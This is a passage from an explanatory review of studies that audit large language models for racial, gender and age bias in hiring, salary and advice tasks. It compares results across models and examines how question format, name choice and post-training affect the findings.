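| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

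(The dates are those in the paper. Anthropic actually released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, which makes no difference to the comparison with 2023.)

None of the 13 newer models favoured White-associated names. Nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, and seven still did after a correction for testing 14 models at once. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women.

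GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap is about as large as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. Gao and colleagues call it larger because they compare it with an estimate of 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation. But the model invited 91% of applicants, so its gap amounts to only about 2% more invitations for White-associated names, compared with 50% more callbacks from the employers in Boston and Chicago. The model's preference is easier to see in its rejection rates, which were about 8% for applicants with White-associated names and 10% for those with Black-associated names.

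The gaps are also hard to compare because the models invite different numbers of applicants. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap in the table, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had the stronger preference among pairs that got two different answers. In those pairs, Llama 3.1 8B invited the applicant with the Black-associated name 60% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo invited the applicant with the White-associated name 68% of the time.

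### How much rests on one old model

The reversal between generations depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023 that Gao and colleagues tested. That model may not have been typical of its time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Tamkin and colleagues that found favouritism towards women and minorities, and that experiment must have tested a model from 2023 or earlier.

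Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, most of them from 2023. They gave the models 120 real, anonymous résumés and indicated gender with either women's and men's names or gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, so some models favoured women before 2024.

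Gao and colleagues also report that models with a larger gap in favour of White-associated names tend to have a larger gap in favour of men. They take this as a sign that a single change in training moved both gaps. The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the newer models, a preference for Black-associated names therefore does not predict how strongly a model favours women.

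### What later training changes

If the associations in the training text alone determined the outcome, most models would favour White-associated names, as the 2017 embeddings did. Something between the text and the decision must be able to weaken those associations or reverse their effect.

Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model the pro-White pattern, and that post-training pushed the models of 2024 past neutral before newer methods brought some of them back. In post-training, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers compared only finished models, which also differ in size and training text.

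Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) come closer to a test in *Monocultural Biases*, which compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of ten open models from 2025 or later. In each trial, a model read a job vacancy and two profiles and chose whom to call for an interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, gender and age, using names from Kline and colleagues. The trials covered 76 occupations, with 121,600 requests per model version.

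On average, the post-trained versions chose Black applicants about 1.5 percentage points more often than the pretrained versions did, and women 1.1 points more often. Two models accounted for nearly all of the change for race. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 chose Black applicants 7.1 points less often than White ones, and post-training reduced this gap to 0.2 points. The pretrained version of Granite 4 chose Black applicants 6.5 points less often than White ones, while the post-trained version chose them 1.0 point more often.

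Post-training can therefore remove a large racial gap, but not reliably. In the other eight models, it hardly changed the gap on average, so it can't be the general reason for a preference for Black-associated names. The training text may have changed, or developers may now filter it differently. Bone and colleagues' models are too recent to explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved as it did.

Post-training most clearly affected how the models treated age, which the profiles indicated by graduation date rather than name. Post-trained versions chose older applicants 3.6 points less often, with declines in eight of the ten models. A developer who checks only for race and gender bias would miss this change.

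Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would choose the other candidate more than half of the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this increase came from agreement about qualifications, not from shared biases, but agreement can also make a small gap matter more. In the field experiment, a Black applicant whom one company ignored could try another, and many companies had small gaps. If most employers use similar models, the next application may face the same preference.

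### The same model and a different question

Which group a model favors can also depend on the question it is asked. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment, the models that were more likely to hire women also tended to rate them as better qualified. But when the researchers asked what salary to offer for the same résumés, all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The gap was small, under 3 cents per dollar for every model across all industries.

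*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pay gap from a larger experiment. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions.

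This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini. That model invited women to interviews more often than men, but as an ordinary recruiter it estimated $899 more for the men's versions. However, the two versions of a résumé also differed in pronouns and titles, and Keita and colleagues had added stereotypical descriptions. For example, a woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

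To separate these, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and varied the name, title and pronouns independently of the descriptions. In the ordinary recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by $911 in Mistral, $1,171 in Llama and $1,208 in DeepSeek. In GPT-4o mini they lowered it by $329, a difference that could be due to chance. The "masculine" descriptions raised the estimate in every model and in both roles. The descriptions were therefore responsible for the men's advantage in GPT-4o mini, which largely resolves the contradiction for that model.

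In the senior role, only Llama still gave a significantly higher estimate for a man's name, title and pronouns. So the instructions matter as well as the question, although describing the recruiter as trained in fairness didn't remove the overall gap in any model.

Differences between racial groups were much less consistent than those between women and men. In the ordinary recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, while Llama did so in none. Each group's résumés also mentioned different associations and activities, so even the clear differences can't be attributed to names.

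### Why the audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether question format could explain the conflicting results. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and specified their main test before collecting any data.

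Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, evaluated applications based on 12 profiles in each field from *AgentFairBench*, with each profile appearing under 40 different names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons with White applicants remained significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no detectable difference between the rating and ranking results.

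This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. Black-associated names got slightly higher ratings in hiring, by 0.047 points, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Most of Gao and colleagues' models showed a difference in the same direction, but this one was not statistically significant after the correction. When the researchers planted artificial gaps in the medical rankings, they measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

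Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no decisions conflict more clearly with Gao and colleagues' results. Black-associated names were 0.2 points less likely to get a callback, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This pooled result makes an average advantage as large as the 0.67 to 1.60 points that three of the four models from 2026 gave these names in Gao and colleagues' test unlikely. One of those three, Qwen3.5-397B, was tested in both experiments, but Vohra and Ravikiran's figure averages it with four other models.

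The number of profiles may explain part of the disagreement. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is borderline. With 12 profiles, a model may accept some and reject the others whatever the name, and the narrow interval suggests that this often happened. Gao and colleagues' thousands of postings probably included many more borderline cases.

Bhetwal and colleagues concluded that models prefer White-associated names, the opposite of Gao and colleagues' conclusion. They gave five small models 30 sentences with a blank, such as one about someone filling out taxes, and asked which of two first names fitted better. The models nearly always had to choose without information about the people, and being chosen was not necessarily an advantage. For example, the models were especially likely to choose women's names for a sentence about fighting with a spouse.

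The order of the names affected the choice far more than the names themselves did. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. At 22 to 1, the model chooses the first name about 96% of the time, so demographic associations can have very little effect. Bhetwal and colleagues put the names in random order, so the order doesn't favour any group on average.

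Race had the weakest effect of the four name characteristics they analysed, after gender, age and popularity. Only three of the five models preferred White-associated names, although they write that all five did. One of the two exceptions is listed in the results as Llama 3.1 8B, which had the strongest preference for Black-associated names in Gao and colleagues' table. (The paper lists a different version of Llama elsewhere, so this may not be the same model.) The two studies' results may therefore differ mostly because the researchers tested different models.

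Gao and colleagues used distinctively Black and White names, while Bhetwal and colleagues drew theirs from the 500 most popular names for each sex in the 1980s and 2010s. Popular names are less distinctive, and tokenizers split them less often.

Order also affected Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, though much less. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to say that the order effect was larger.

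The rankings also show how easily an audit can fail to measure anything. When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties between names don't show that the models were fair, or that they recognised the test and hid their preferences. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias, whether the applications differed in name or in one of these other details. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications varied, and balanced the names so that every group had equally strong applications.

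The researchers found a false reversal in their own data when they skipped this kind of balancing. After they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring applications, ratings for Black-associated names seemed to fall by 0.32 points, but those names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

### Whether a name can stand for a group

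All these audits use names to represent groups, but Gautam and colleagues argue that names often represent groups poorly. They cite a study that compared the output of name-based classifiers with how nearly 20,000 social science authors identified themselves. The classifiers mislabelled fewer than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean, but between 55% and 75% of those who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African.

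Job applicants in an audit are invented, so researchers can't mistake their race. The audit works as long as readers associate each name with the intended group, and Gautam and colleagues accept that some names indicate how others see a person better than how that person identifies. But a name's associations can vary by place. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. People in Germany also associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, so an employer there who rejects a Kevin may be reacting to class.

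Bone and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that they used about 500 names for each combination of race and gender, so associations specific to a few names could not produce their results. Using many names addresses the problem of names like Jamal, which may bring a particular person to mind. But if most of the names in a group also suggest a lower income, averaging over more of them doesn't remove that association.

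*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names with other signs of a person's group. Young and Matthews cite this experiment, which used 14.8 million prompts. Three models gave advice on health, salaries and legal problems. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, an earlier conversation, African American English or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male".

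In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues gave racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. About a third of the time, a researcher who used only one cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from most cues. Names seldom caused this problem, mainly because they produced little or no racial gap.

Tonneau and colleagues also used three lists of names from different sources, with little overlap between them. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.99 between lists, but also between Black-associated and White-associated names. The agreement between lists must therefore come mostly from the effect of giving the model any name at all, which makes it weaker evidence that the choice of list doesn't matter.

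The models may not have linked the names to race. When the researchers asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" for only 5% to 11% of the prompts with Black-associated names, and GPT-5.2 for 9% to 36%, depending on the list. Both were right more than 99% of the time when the prompt stated the user's race. Gemini identified most of the Black voters in Dasanaike's test as Black, but it had their full names and had to pick a group.

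If changing the name barely changes a model's output, the model may treat the two groups alike, or it may never have connected the names with the groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name before using it. Researchers could ask a model the same question, though its answer may not match what affects its decisions. Tonneau and colleagues found that the race a model inferred usually predicted its advice better than the race the prompt was meant to signal, which suggests that the check would be worthwhile.

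### Users' own names

A chatbot can also have access to its user's name. ChatGPT's memory feature can store the name for later conversations, and in 2024 it was available in about 15% of users' chats. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the user's name changed the answers.

Researchers took the first messages of real conversations and had language models answer each one again under different stored names. They used only first messages because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next. The final collection of 1.1 million messages covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a résumé. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers so that the researchers didn't have to read private conversations.

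For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to the woman. The test didn't show it which answer belonged to which name. An earlier version did, and GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a stereotype, often even after the researchers swapped the names.

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so some pairs of responses will match a stereotype by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reverse a stereotype from the share that fit it. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot suggests education projects to 60% of women and 50% of men, then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of pairs fit the stereotype, and 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, reverse it. The net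 rate is 10%, which equals the difference between 60% and 50%. It would be zero if the chatbot suggested education projects equally often to women and men.

Across a random sample of conversations, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when it was asked to write a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) notes that individual users are unlikely to notice such rare differences, but that the differences could still do harm in aggregate.

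The results for race are less certain than those for gender. When people judged 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes, the correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86. In similar checks for race, it was 0.75 for stereotypes about Asian people, 0.67 for Black people and 0.34 for Hispanic people. The study reports lower rates of harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but GPT-4o may have missed some that people would recognise or flagged some that they wouldn't.

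Eloundou and colleagues also tested some models before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. At that stage, when the question was "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered 11 for both names. Across four models and four tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning as after it.

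This comparison holds the model and its pretraining text fixed, so it is good evidence that later training can weaken learned associations between names and gender. Part of the improvement may come from better answers, since the correct result of a division can't contain a stereotype. The stereotypes also shrank towards zero without reversing, so this doesn't explain why many hiring models favour women or Black applicants.
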